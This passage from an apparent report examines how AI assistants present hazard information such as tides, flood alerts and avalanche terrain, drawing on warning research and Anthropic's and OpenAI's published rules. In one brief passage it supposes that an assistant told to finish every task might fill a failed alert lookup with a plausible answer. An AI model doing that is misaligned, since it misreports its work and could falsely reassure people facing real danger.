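This comes to 93% when k is 10 and 99.3% when k is 100. The percentages come from trivia questions, so they aren't a sound basis for a rule about evacuation advice. But the calculation suggests that an assistant with no current information about a dangerous place should give a brief answer and put the link first. The researchers also suggest drawing attention to sources by placing them above the explanation.

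### Reading the tide table

A person who follows the link still has to understand the page. The walkers on Cader Idris had the right wind forecast but misjudged it, and many more people have similar trouble with tide tables.

Bangor University and the RNLI surveyed 1,368 people across the UK and Ireland. Only 24% could read a tide table correctly. Four in ten had little or no understanding of tides, and half claimed to check tide times before visiting a beach. Of those who had been cut off or nearly cut off, about two thirds had been doing an activity that should have kept them out of the water, such as walking or running. Nearly 60% were surprised by how fast the tide came in.

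These figures imply that referring people to the official tide times has a limited benefit. If checking tide tables and understanding them are unrelated, about 12% of people now do both. Persuading everyone to check would double that to 24%, but the other 76% could not use the tables reliably. If the people who understand the tables are the ones who already check them, a referral would achieve even less.

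The RNLI describes a family who had checked the tide times before visiting Fleetwood beach in north-west England but did not know that high and low tide come at different times. They walked out, found the sea too deep and turned back. By then the rock pools they had passed were knee-deep, and the water soon reached their waists. A lifeboat rescued them. A link to a tide table would not have helped, because they had already looked up the times.

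Tide tables also don't show where local geography can leave people cut off. Elisabeth Morris-Webb, a lead researcher on the survey, points out that the tide can fill barely noticeable creeks behind people on a sandbank, or close off a small bay by covering the way round a headland. Bangor University advises visitors to avoid islands, sandbanks and headland walks on a rising tide, and to know their exits. The RNLI tells people who cannot read a tide table to ask for local advice.

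An assistant could help by turning the table into an instruction, such as "Low water is at 14:10 and the tide rises after that, so start back before then." But ChatGPT's mistake at Sully Island shows the risk of having a model read the table. A safer design would use ordinary software to take the time from the official data and leave the model to explain it. For a causeway, the assistant would also need the safe crossing times. Where a live source gives a direct answer, as the traffic lights at Sully Island do, the assistant should refer people to that source rather than to a table.

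### A chatbot for hurricane preparation

Most of these experiments used puzzles or trivia. One used a real hazard and a working chatbot, though it tested tone rather than uncertainty. In *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked 441 Black, Hispanic and white residents of Florida to imagine that forecasters expected a hurricane in the coming weeks. Participants then chatted for about seven minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot playing a member of the state's emergency management team. The chatbot used either formal language or slang and emojis, and for some Black and Hispanic participants it also adapted its advice to their community.

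The formal chatbot seemed about one point less friendly on a seven-point scale. Among people who found the chatbot equally friendly, the formal version seemed 0.58 points more credible. People who found it more credible were more likely to say they would look for information from state and local agencies, share what they had learned and feel prepared. That is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people can trust a chatbot and still want official information.

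The University of Florida's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Can Help Diverse Communities Prepare for Florida Hurricanes* announces a study published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in January 2025 and quotes the researchers' conclusion that credible chatbots "encourage people to seek, share, and act on disaster information". The evidence for "encourage" is weaker than the word suggests, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's tone but not how credible people found it. A person who already trusts the authorities may find an official-sounding chatbot credible and also plan to consult the county's website.

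The effect of tone itself was tiny. Each point of friendliness went with 0.45 points of credibility, so the formal chatbot lost most of what it gained:

0.58 − (1.00 × 0.45) = 0.13 points

The assigned tone had almost no correlation with any of the three preparedness outcomes (all between −0.03 and 0.03). A city that makes its chatbot sound more official should therefore not expect residents to prepare better.

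The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, and it measured what people intended to do in an imaginary emergency. Much of the advice on preparing for a hurricane does not change. An official tone might make an outdated evacuation order more believable, but this experiment could not detect that.

### From the laboratory to the beach

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that participants in classic studies make a single decision to accept or reject a recommendation, whereas a chatbot user can rephrase the question, ask for reasons or look elsewhere. A user on a beach can also look at the water. Some users may check out of habit, whatever they think of the chatbot.

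Other differences make errors more likely outside the laboratory. Bo and colleagues had people answer each question before seeing any advice, which already encouraged them to think. A tourist usually asks the assistant first. The AI in the experiments was also wrong about half the time. Real assistants are right far more often, so their users get little practice at catching mistakes.

The stakes also differ. In the experiment with logic questions and jars, participants could lose at most a 26-cent bonus through bad answers. Higher stakes should make people more careful, but experience can make them less so. LeClerc cites evidence that rare events seem less likely to people who learn about them from experience than to those who read a description. If a crossing went wrong 2% of the time, 36% of people who made it fifty times would never have had trouble, and they may give little weight to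 an assistant's warning.

Timing may be the biggest difference between these experiments and a real hazard. Participants who got links with their answers could open them immediately, but someone halfway across a causeway may have no phone signal and only minutes to act. "Check the official page" is easiest to follow the evening before, when there is time to read the page and change the plan. Checking then is enough for a tide table, but a page about a fire or flood may change overnight, so the assistant should also tell people to check again before they set out.

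## Field research on public warnings

Sociologists have been interviewing survivors of floods, hurricanes and chemical accidents since the 1950s, including those who fled and those who stayed. These people were in real danger, whereas people in a laboratory know that nothing will happen to them if they ignore a warning. Most of this work is older than AI assistants, and none of the studies below tested one. But they cover what people do between getting a warning and acting on it, which can now include asking a chatbot.

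### From hearing a warning to acting on it

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), which reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes the steps most people go through in responding to a warning. A person has to hear the warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that it applies to them, decide what to do and then manage to do it. The order can vary, and some people skip a step.

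A warning can fail at any stage. Some people are out of range of the siren. Two people who hear the same flood warning may picture different things, one a wall of water and the other a wet pavement. A 50% chance can sound certain to some people and unlikely to matter to others. A family may decide to leave and then lose time looking for a missing pet.

If 90% of people get through each of the six steps, about 53% (0.9^6) end up protecting themselves. The 90% is an assumption, but the example shows how nearly half the public can end up unprotected even when few people drop out at each step.

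Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, add that people also respond to what they see around them, such as rising water or neighbours packing a car. In their model, a person then works through five questions. The table applies them to a walker whose phone has just shown a flood warning.

| Question | What the walker needs to know |
|---|---|
| Is the threat real? | Whether the warning is genuine and still active |
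| Do I need to protect myself? | Whether the path is inside the warned area |
| What could I do? | The options, such as turning back or taking the ridge |
| Which option is best? | Which route avoids the river and is short enough |
| Do I have to act now? | When the water could reach the path |

An assistant that relies on its training can help with the third question and part of the fourth. The others depend on the alert itself. When people cannot answer one of these questions with a clear yes or no, they stop and look for more information if they think they have time. Lindell and Perry point out that an ambiguous warning can keep people searching until it is too late to act.

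### Checking with other people first

Researchers call this search for confirmation "milling." PreventionWeb traces the word, which comes from the sociology of crowds, to Turner and Killian, who described people "milling about" while the group works out what to do. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reports that milling happens regardless of the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it.

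In January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a mistaken alert about an incoming missile. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most surveyed residents looked for more information instead of immediately seeking shelter. The delay did no harm because the alert was false, but in a flash flood it could leave people unable to escape.

After a severe flood in Boulder, Colorado, Bean, Liu and colleagues asked residents when they had started checking local media (*Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, 2014). About a third had started before the first phone alert, and the share rose to almost half within 15 minutes of it. The alert may therefore have prompted about one person in six to turn to the news.

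People who confirm a warning before acting on it start later but are more likely to follow it, so authorities shouldn't try to eliminate this search for confirmation, known as milling. Its value depends on how long it takes and what people find.

People used to confirm warnings by phoning relatives, which jammed the lines, or by turning on the radio. An assistant could help them confirm a warning much faster by opening the active alert and giving a definite answer. A vague reply that recommends consulting several sources would delay them.

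False reassurance is especially harmful at this stage. If someone who has just received a genuine warning asks an assistant with no access to alerts whether it is serious, the answer may give them a reason to stay where they are.

An assistant can also appear to be a second source when it isn't one. Lindell and Perry found that people typically confirm a warning through a different source and channel. If the assistant has only read the same Weather Service alert as the user, its answer can confirm that the alert is genuine, but it adds no evidence that the forecasters are right. Searching social media may not help either, since many recent posts will come from people still trying to find out what is happening.

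### What a complete warning contains

Mileti and Sorensen recommend that every warning cover five things: who is issuing it, what the hazard is, where it will strike, how much time people have and what they should do. Each needs more detail than officials tend to give. A warning that a dam may break should include the height and speed of the water. Authorities who tell people to get to high ground should define it, for example as anywhere higher than the top of City Hall, because one neighbourhood's high ground is lower than another's. In the Boulder survey, residents who had received a phone alert and heard the sirens disagreed widely about what "proceed to higher ground" meant.

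Bean and colleagues tested the five parts by showing American adults either a complete alert or one with a single part missing. The table gives the share of participants who scored above the median on each measure. A high score for milling is bad because it means people intended to look for more information before acting.

| Version of the alert | Understood the advice | Understood the risk | Felt it applied to them | Milling |
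|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |
| No hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No place | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| No action | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |

When an alert left out the recommended action, far fewer people understood what to do, and more planned to search for more information. Fewer people understood the risk or thought it concerned them when the alert didn't name the hazard. Some incomplete alerts scored higher than the complete one, but those differences were not statistically reliable, so they don't justify leaving out the source.

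An assistant should therefore begin with the action and the hazard. It can also fill gaps in an official message. Lindell and Perry describe contaminated-water notices that recommend boiling drinking water but don't specify whether people also need to boil water for making ice, brushing their teeth or rinsing vegetables. If the notice names the contaminant, an assistant can answer most of these questions from training, because boiling kills germs but does not remove chemicals.

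### Whether the warning covers this place

American phone alerts have often given the location only as "in this area". More than a quarter of the people in Boulder who received one did not think it was meant for them.

A map can make an alert feel more relevant if it shows the reader's own position. Bean and colleagues added one of two maps to a 90-character alert. The first showed which areas were affected, and the second also marked where the reader was. Among people who saw no map, 48% scored above the median for feeling that the alert applied to them, compared with 43% of those who saw the first map and 64% of those who saw the second. A reply that only names the county under a flood warning resembles the first map. An assistant that knows where the user is should state whether they are inside the warned area.

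People who are thinking of entering an alert zone may need its alerts as much as people already inside it. The National Academies describe research on the mistaken belief that only those inside want them. A phone alert for a canyon won't reach a family 60 miles away who plan to drive into it tomorrow. An assistant helping them plan the trip could check for alerts there even if they don't ask about the weather.

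### Longer and shorter alerts

At the time of these experiments, phone alerts were limited to 90 characters, about one short sentence. Bean and colleagues compared these alerts with messages of 140 and 1,380 characters for three hazards. The percentages are again the shares of people who scored above the median.

| Measure and hazard | 90 characters | 140 characters | 1,380 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
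| Understanding: radiological | 28% | 34% | 62% |
| Understanding: active shooter | 33% | 54% | 59% |
| Understanding: tsunami | 51% | 51% | 74% |
| Milling: radiological | 67% | 68% | 51% |
| Milling: active shooter | 53% | 38% | 52% |
| Milling: tsunami | 52% | 46% | 48% |

Averaged equally across the three hazards, understanding rises from 37% to 46% and then to 65%, while milling falls from 57% to 51% and then barely changes. The longest messages therefore explained what to do much better, but they did not reliably make people readier to act without checking. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) concludes that longer warnings reduce searching and so shorten the delay. The table's figures fit that conclusion well for the radiological alert and poorly for the other two.

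Longer alerts also helped people set aside what they already believed about a hazard. How well people understood alerts of 90 or 140 characters depended partly on which hazard was described, but at 1,380 characters the difference between hazards was no longer statistically significant.

In 2016, US regulators decided to raise the limit to 360 characters, a length that these experiments did not test. An assistant has no such limit, and 1,380 characters is only about 230 words. The long alerts added specific instructions from an authority, unlike the explanations in the earlier experiment, which made people more likely to accept wrong answers by giving them reasons to believe an AI that was wrong half the time. An assistant that has the official alert should pass on all five parts, but writing more does not help if it has no alert.

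The evidence on links in alerts is mixed. Boulder residents whose alerts contained a link started checking the media and avoiding flooded areas sooner than those whose alerts had none, though this was not a randomized comparison. The National Academies cite research in which people under stress read only a few words of an alert and were unlikely to open a link. An AI assistant's reply should therefore give people enough to act on in its first few words.

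Frightening people did not seem to help. In Boulder, how afraid people felt was unrelated to how soon they checked the news or avoided the flood.

### Stating the time

Information about timing seems to have mattered a great deal during the flood, although leaving it out did no measurable harm in the laboratory. Bean and colleagues asked Boulder residents how much information their alerts had contained about each element. Only the amount of information about when the flood would come was reliably associated with a shorter delay before people began avoiding flood areas.

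One explanation is that the laboratory participants had no deadline. The survey has a weakness too, because people who took the flood seriously may have remembered the timing better. It would still be a mistake to treat the time as optional because of an experiment that involved no real flood.

American phone alerts gave the time when the message would expire, which Bean and colleagues call confusing and "potentially life-threatening". A reader who sees "until 9:30 p.m." may think the flood will arrive at 9:30, or that there is no need to move before then. Bean and colleagues found that alerts would work better if they gave the time left until impact. An assistant that repeats the expiry time without explaining it will pass on the confusion.

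A countdown works badly in a chat because the reply stays on the screen. Suppose an assistant writes at 14:00 that water will reach a path in 40 minutes. A walker who reads this at 14:20 may expect the water at 15:00, 20 minutes after it is due. A clock time avoids this problem. In Mileti and Sorensen's sample tsunami warning, the waves will not arrive before 10 p.m., and people should be north of a certain highway by 9:45. A good reply about the path would likewise give separate times for the hazard and the deadline: "Water could reach the path from 14:40. Be off it by 14:20." It would also give the time of the official warning and the time the assistant checked it.

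More notice isn't always better. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier research on tornadoes in which warnings issued up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning. People may decide that a warning was a false alarm if no tornado appears soon. The casualty figures may also partly reflect differences between storms, if the most violent ones are both the deadliest and the easiest to detect early. The National Academies give a different ideal notice, between 15 and just over 30 minutes.

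This research supports including the hazard's expected arrival time in a warning, so that people don't mistake a quiet hour for the end of the danger. It doesn't justify withholding a warning from someone planning a hike.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Officials often worry that people will ignore warnings after too many false alarms. Mileti and Sorensen call this a myth, as long as someone explains why the danger did not arrive. They cite hurricanes, where about 70% of evacuation warnings were false alarms and people were still willing to leave. If a warning comes true 30% of the time, leaving is worthwhile when it would prevent a loss more than 3.3 times the cost of evacuating.

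Some researchers who study public warnings generally advise warning when in doubt, because staying silent before a disaster has worse consequences than a warning that proves unnecessary. They make an exception for false alarms that are frequent and unexplained and that require a burdensome response.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons explains that a tornado is more likely to kill people where the ratio is above average than where it is below. By the time of that article, forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings, which reduces false alarms but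 also means that they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, found no evidence that false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a resident's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether they took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. People who believed that false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

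The two results are hard to reconcile, partly because one is based on casualties and the other on a survey. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but they do not show whether the victims ignored a warning, never heard it or had nowhere safe to go. In a survey, researchers can ask people directly, but some may describe themselves as more careful than they are, and anyone who died is left out. A small drop in response could also lead to more deaths yet be too slight for a survey to detect. The survey weakens the simplest version of the theory, in which people count false alarms and stop responding after too many, but it does not establish that false alarms are harmless.

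Assistants may be in a worse position than forecasters. In the weather experiment, the model often gave false alarms when it had no alerts, and an assistant's false alarms will usually go unexplained. Forecasters can go on television to explain why a hurricane turned out to sea, but when a hiker cancels a trip on an assistant's advice, the conversation is normally over, and the hiker may never learn whether the warning was reasonable.

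### Alerts that reach the wrong people or last too long

A warning that was correct when issued can be wrong for someone who reads it later or elsewhere. The National Academies describe research in which people who received alerts meant for small zones forwarded them to people outside those zones. Someone who should shelter indoors could then receive an instruction to evacuate. Social media make this more likely because posts can reach people anywhere and screenshots may omit the place and date.

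Old messages also keep circulating. Beaty argues that corrections often come after a post has reached most of its audience, and puts the typical half-life of engagement with a viral post at under two hours. With a half-life of two hours, a correction that appears after four hours is too late for 75% of the engagement. The same problem affects genuine forecasts that become outdated. By the time forecasters move a storm's expected track, most of the people who will ever see a popular post about the old track may have seen it.

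In an opinion article, Beaty proposes that authorities announce the all-clear as deliberately as the original warning. The article doesn't test this proposal, but the proposal addresses a real gap, because people have a strong incentive to share a dramatic warning and much less reason to share the news that it has ended.

Users will show assistants warning messages, sometimes as screenshots, and ask whether they are true. A tsunami warning from last July may be genuine but no longer apply, so "Yes, that is a real warning" could be as misleading as calling it fake. The assistant needs to establish who issued the message, when, and for which place, and then look for the alert that is active now. If a screenshot has no date, the assistant can check the current alert without first working out when the message was sent.

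### Digital tools in avalanche terrain

Avalanche safety researchers have long studied why people with good information make bad decisions. *From Human Factors to Human-Technology Factors* (Hartmann and Smith, 2026), by a computer scientist and a ski guide, applies this research to apps, maps and chatbots. It starts from six known traps: familiar terrain, the wish for acceptance, commitment to a plan, deference to an apparent expert, the race for untouched snow, and the presence of other people. It then describes 16 ways technology could reduce or worsen these traps.

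Researchers use the term "digital expert halo" for the authority that information gains by appearing on a screen. In a 2019 accident in Colorado, a group had used a map coloured by steepness to find a slope of less than 30 degrees, which skiers generally treat as safer from avalanches. The slope they chose measured 32 to 34 degrees. Some common maps are built from squares ten metres wide, so they can miss a small cliff and still look precise.

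In Norway, skiers triggered an avalanche after following a saved GPS track that they assumed was a safe winter route, though somebody may have recorded it in summer. Heatmaps, which show where many people have travelled, combine trips from different days and seasons. A bright line across a slope is good evidence that a route exists, but not that it is safe today. An assistant that summarises years of trip reports could make a route seem safe in the same way, since a dozen favourable reports may all come from days with stable snow.

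Hartmann and Smith warn that chatbots' recommendations can look authoritative without being tailored to current conditions. Their only examples are the rescues at Lions Bay and on Mount Shasta, which are weak evidence for that claim. They also describe many of the links they draw as speculative.

They also find that the same tool can both help and harm, so they don't advise skiers to avoid technology. A steepness map can show that a familiar route crosses several avalanche paths, even if it misses a cliff. An assistant might help most by prompting skiers to look for signs of danger that no app can detect, such as fresh cracks in the snow around them.

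### Admitting what is unknown

Officials seldom know everything when they have to issue a warning. Warning research advises them to admit what they don't know and still be definite about what people should do. In Mileti and Sorensen's example of an expected earthquake, the authorities cannot know which buildings will survive and should say so, but they can still add that most people will be safer if they go home now. In another example, officials do not know whether a bomb threat is real but have decided to empty the building anyway.

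The National Academies cite advice that warnings should sound confident even when the facts are ambiguous. This seems to conflict with the experiments on expressions of doubt. An assistant that copied only the confident tone would hide its ignorance. It can resolve the conflict by admitting what it doesn't know and saying clearly what to do: "I don't know whether the ford is passable. Don't cross until you have checked the river level."

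When a warning changes, Mileti and Sorensen recommend repeating what the last message said, then explaining what is different and why. Otherwise, people who remember the first version have to guess which one to believe. An assistant that told a user on Friday that a trail was open, and learns on Saturday that it has closed, should mention Friday's answer and say when the trail closed. Small errors also matter, because people who notice a misspelled street name in a warning may wonder what else is wrong with it.

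They also suggest announcing when the next message will come, for instance every 15 minutes on the same station, which they expect to keep people's attention on official information and reduce rumours. These recommendations rest mainly on case studies and surveys after individual disasters, so the evidence for them is less direct than that from the alert experiments. But they are easy to follow, and they suit situations where people will look for more information anyway.

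An ordinary chatbot can't promise the next update, because it normally does nothing until the user writes again, but it can pass on the authority's schedule. If a tsunami message issued at 15:10 is due for an update within 60 minutes, the assistant can tell the user to check the warning center's page again by 16:10 and to stay away from the shore in the meantime.

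## What developers' rules and public authorities ask for

Researchers advise officials to admit what they do not know and still be clear about what people should do. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on the same subject for their AI assistants. Both companies want the assistant to mention that its knowledge may be out of date, but their rules give little detail about live hazards. Public authorities tend to advise people simply to use the official source instead.

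### Anthropic's instructions about old knowledge

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the hidden instructions that open some conversations in the company's own apps. One paragraph is about the knowledge cutoff, which it puts at the end of June 2026. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone today, and the app fills in today's date. The model therefore gets both of the dates it needs to work out how old its information is. The same paragraph covers several situations:

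- For current events, Claude gives the latest information it has, notes that it may be outdated and points to web search.
- If a user mentions a later event, Claude neither confirms nor denies it without a search.
- If Claude has no real basis for a fact, it admits that it doesn't know.
- "Wherever its knowledge could be superseded", Claude mentions this and directs the user to web search.

Suppose Claude learned in training that a coast road was open in June, and someone asks in December whether it is open. Under the first rule, Claude would reply that the road was open in June, that this may have changed, and that a web search would help. That order suits a question about who runs a ministry, but for a road in a storm, it puts the reassuring part first, and that is the part a hurried reader is most likely to read. Claude could still follow the rule if it began with "I haven't checked whether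 the road is open today."

The rule about later events would help during an emergency. If a user asks why the authorities cancelled a tsunami warning, Claude should not assume that they did. In the news study, several models accepted false premises in the researchers' questions.

The rules direct people to web search rather than to the responsible authority. When a user asks about a trail, Claude could name the ranger station instead, so that the user is less likely to end up on an old blog post.

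Anthropic sometimes corrects outdated information by hand. In a system prompt, it instructs Claude to recommend the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of the one run by NEDA, another American charity, because NEDA's line no longer works. This one sentence fixes the problem in every conversation that uses the prompt. The method works well for a phone number that rarely changes, but nobody could list every closed trail and bridge in a system prompt.

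The published rules also cover only part of what Claude does. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one system prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when search is turned on. The public can therefore read how Claude should admit that it has not looked something up, but not when it should search. The programmer Willison (2026) is pleased that Anthropic shares its prompts and their past versions, but regrets that it leaves out those for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

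These prompts do not apply when another company builds an app on Claude. A hiking company, for example, has to write its own paragraph on outdated knowledge, as Fadurudeen did for Stormwise with mixed results.

### OpenAI's ranking of answers

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The October 2025 version lists outdated information as a cause of uncertainty, whether it comes from the knowledge cutoff or from "rapidly changing circumstances". The assistant should express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. By that test, an assistant should always say that it has not checked a ford's current condition, because the user may be about to cross it.

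If the assistant is not confident enough, it should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or say that it can't give a confident answer. OpenAI ranks possible results from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

When to stay silent depends on how bad the mistakes are, so the ranking does not determine it. The values in this table are invented for illustration, and both columns follow OpenAI's order.

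| Result | "The campsite office is open" | "The ford is safe to cross" |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 10 | 10 |
| Hedged and right | 8 | 8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −6 | −600 |
| Confident and wrong | −10 | −1,000 |

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. For the ford, a hedged answer is better than none if

8p > 600(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 98.7%. A confident answer is better than a hedged one only above 99.5%. For the campsite office, the same two thresholds are 43% and 67%. An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore state the office hours plainly but decline to call the ford safe. It can still tell the user how to check the river level, so "no answer" need not mean an unhelpful reply.

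OpenAI's wording advice fits the experiments on readers fairly well. Most of its sample phrases are in the first person, such as "I'm not sure" and "If my information is up to date", and first-person doubt was the kind that clearly made people more accurate in the medical experiment. OpenAI also says the assistant should not give percentages unless asked, which is sensible when it has no data to base them on.

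One of OpenAI's examples is less suitable for hazards. In it, a user asks for the population of Paraguay, and the assistant should search the web and begin its answer with "As of January 8, 2025". It hardly matters for a population whether that date belongs to the estimate or to the search, but an assistant answering a question about a flood could attach today's date to a river level from last week. It needs to give both the time of the measurement and the time it checked.

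OpenAI gives its instructions different levels of authority. Its instruction to express uncertainty is a "guideline", the lowest level, which a developer or user can override without mentioning it. A travel company that asked for short, cheerful answers might therefore get fewer warnings that information may be out of date. The instruction to avoid factual errors has a higher level, and OpenAI has fixed rules against causing direct physical harm. Deciding whether leaving out a warning about a closed road would break those rules requires judgement.

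OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists an update of 18 August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are directly relevant to questions about hazards.

### Confidence or subject matter as the trigger

The two companies' rules overlap, but they differ in what should prompt a warning.

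| | Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 | OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a warning | Knowledge that newer events could have replaced | Uncertainty that should affect what the user does |
| What happens next | Claude points the user to web search | The assistant searches, hedges or declines |
| How to word it | Briefly | In everyday language, normally without percentages |
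| Where it applies | Some chats in Anthropic's own apps | All OpenAI models, but others can override it |

Anthropic's trigger, whether newer events could have made a fact outdated, is probably safer for hazards than one based on the model's uncertainty. The experiments on signs of staleness found that a model can be confident in an outdated answer, and it may then not express any uncertainty. Whether a fact could be outdated depends mostly on the subject, so a model can recognize that a road may have closed even when it is confident in its information about that road.

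Neither document is evidence of how the assistants behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. Changing the written instructions can also have little effect, as Amani and colleagues found when they swapped search instructions between models.

However, the companies also try to limit caveats. Anthropic wants them to be brief, so that most of the reply goes to the main answer. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends. Neither aim has to conflict with safety, since a caveat such as "I last had news of this path in June" is short. But a company that trains a model to drop unnecessary caveats needs to test that it still gives the ones users need.

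Developers are also under pressure to make assistants answer quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer at its standard setting because users preferred faster responses. Checking an official page takes time, and impatient users can't see which mistakes the delay prevented.

### Expired pages and failed lookups

An assistant that does search needs rules for handling the results. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) partly covers this in its instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. Claude should search again if the results are off-target, although second attempts often failed too in Kale's experiment. It should also check for a suitable tool before telling a user that it lacks access to something, such as their location or outside data.

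That check would make disclosure more accurate. If someone has connected a source of weather alerts to Claude, "I can't see live alerts" would be false, and Claude should find the source and use it. The instructions do not cover what to do if the source fails to respond. They also tell Claude to see each task through to a complete answer, which could lead a model to fill the gap with something plausible. For a hazard, the most complete answer available may be that Claude tried to check the alerts and could not.

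*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, discusses how far Claude should trust material it retrieves. Claude can reasonably rely on a well-established programming tool, but it should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. This guidance concerns quality, but a page from an excellent source can still be out of date. For example, a national park's closure notice from last October is official and carefully written, but it may be useless today.

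OpenAI's passages on uncertainty and factual errors also contain no guidance on how to treat an expired page. Both companies seem to rely on the model's general judgement, which was often poor in the experiments on outdated documents.

The Common Alerting Protocol's rules on tests, updates and expiry times are more precise, and ordinary code can apply them before the model reads anything. They do not help with a ranger's web page that has no structured fields.

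### Instructions not to discuss the weather

A company that builds on an assistant can also restrict what the assistant talks about. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells Claude, "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." They think Claude should follow this instruction, because the airline probably wants to avoid appearing to predict delays. Claude should tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the subject.

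This works well for a question about delays, because the customer knows that the assistant has not answered and can look elsewhere. That is better than the calm replies Stormwise gave when it had no alerts.

A passenger could also ask whether to drive through floodwater to catch a flight. The airline's reason for the rule does not apply to that question, and not answering could be dangerous. The constitution gives companies less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be, and it gives users some protections that companies cannot remove. Claude can therefore warn the passenger, but it has to recognise that the conversation is now about safety as well as delays. An airline could make this easier by adding an exception to the rule for immediate risks to life.

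### Alert feeds as a built-in source

None of the rules above requires Claude or ChatGPT to check an official alert feed. OpenAI's search tool includes a weather feed, but weather readings were a poor substitute for official alerts in the weather experiment. Google has guidance for authorities that publish alerts, but that does not show that Gemini reads those alerts before it answers a question about a beach.

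Stormwise, the clearest example of a direct connection, covers only the United States. A worldwide assistant would need a feed for each country, and sometimes several, since one agency may issue storm warnings while another orders evacuations.

It would also need decisions that no single authority can make for it, such as how to treat an alert that has no expiry time. A cautious developer might have the assistant describe such an alert as "issued yesterday, current status unknown" until it finds a newer message. Without such a policy, the choice would be left to the model, and two people asking about the same river could get different answers.

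Users can't easily tell which places an assistant covers. Someone who gets accurate flood alerts at home in Arizona may reasonably expect the same on holiday in Portugal. If the assistant's alert feed doesn't cover Portugal, the assistant needs to say so before the traveller relies on it.

### What authorities advise

The plainest advice from authorities is to use official sources instead of an AI assistant. Digital Watch's *AI can mislead on tides and outdoor safety* reports that British maritime authorities recommend the UK Hydrographic Office for tides and the Met Office, the national weather service, for forecasts. The reason it gives is that AI tools may misread tables or local data. The page is a short summary of other news coverage, so it is better evidence of the general message than of any agency's exact policy.

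The sheriff's office, lifeboat charity and rescue teams in the earlier cases gave similar advice after particular incidents. These reminders are useful, but people hear them mostly when a rescue is in the news, and the advice does not help someone already talking to an assistant.

Authorities' practice is more mixed than their advice. Cal Fire has its own chatbot, and the National Weather Service publishes a feed of its alerts for other developers' software. An agency that publishes such a feed has accepted that many people will get its warnings through third-party products, so it has good reason to tell developers how to present the warnings, as well as telling the public where to look.

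### Sending people to the source or summarising it for them

The best argument for sending people to the source is that the authority is responsible for what it publishes. Everyone who opens the page gets the same message, with its date, area and conditions, and anyone who opens it after a correction sees the corrected version. A chatbot can give two people different versions and may leave out a detail that the authority thought essential. Suppose an authority opens a mountain road only until 16:00 and only to vehicles with snow chains. A chatbot that answers "Yes, the road is open" is partly right but omits both conditions, which could leave a family stuck in the snow.

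Developers also have a good argument, which is that people want an answer and often don't check for themselves. Anthropic instructs Opus 4.7 that "Acting with tools is preferred over asking the person to do the lookup themselves." In the experiment on sources, most participants never opened a link, and most people surveyed about tides could not read the table they would have found. An assistant can also translate a notice, find the relevant line in a long list of closures and explain an unfamiliar term.

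An assistant can give both a summary and a link. Suppose an official alert is active. With only a link, the people who do not open it miss the alert. With a summary as well, people are misled only if the summary is wrong and they do not open the link. Let a be the share of summaries that pass on the alert correctly, and let k be how many times worse false reassurance is than getting no answer. If people open the link equally often in both cases, the click rate cancels out, and adding the summary is better when

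k(1 − a) < 1

If 95% of summaries are right, adding one to the link is better as long as false reassurance is less than 20 times as harmful as no answer. If only 80% are right, the limit falls to 5 times. The real limits are probably lower, because people who have an answer are less likely to open the link.

The main disagreement is therefore about accuracy on alert days. A program that reads an active alert and displays its headline, issue time and expiry beside the model's explanation may well be accurate enough, but a model that summarises web search results about an obscure ford may not be. In that case, it would be safer for the assistant to provide a link and state briefly that it has not confirmed the ford's condition.

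### The collapsed bridge in Hickory

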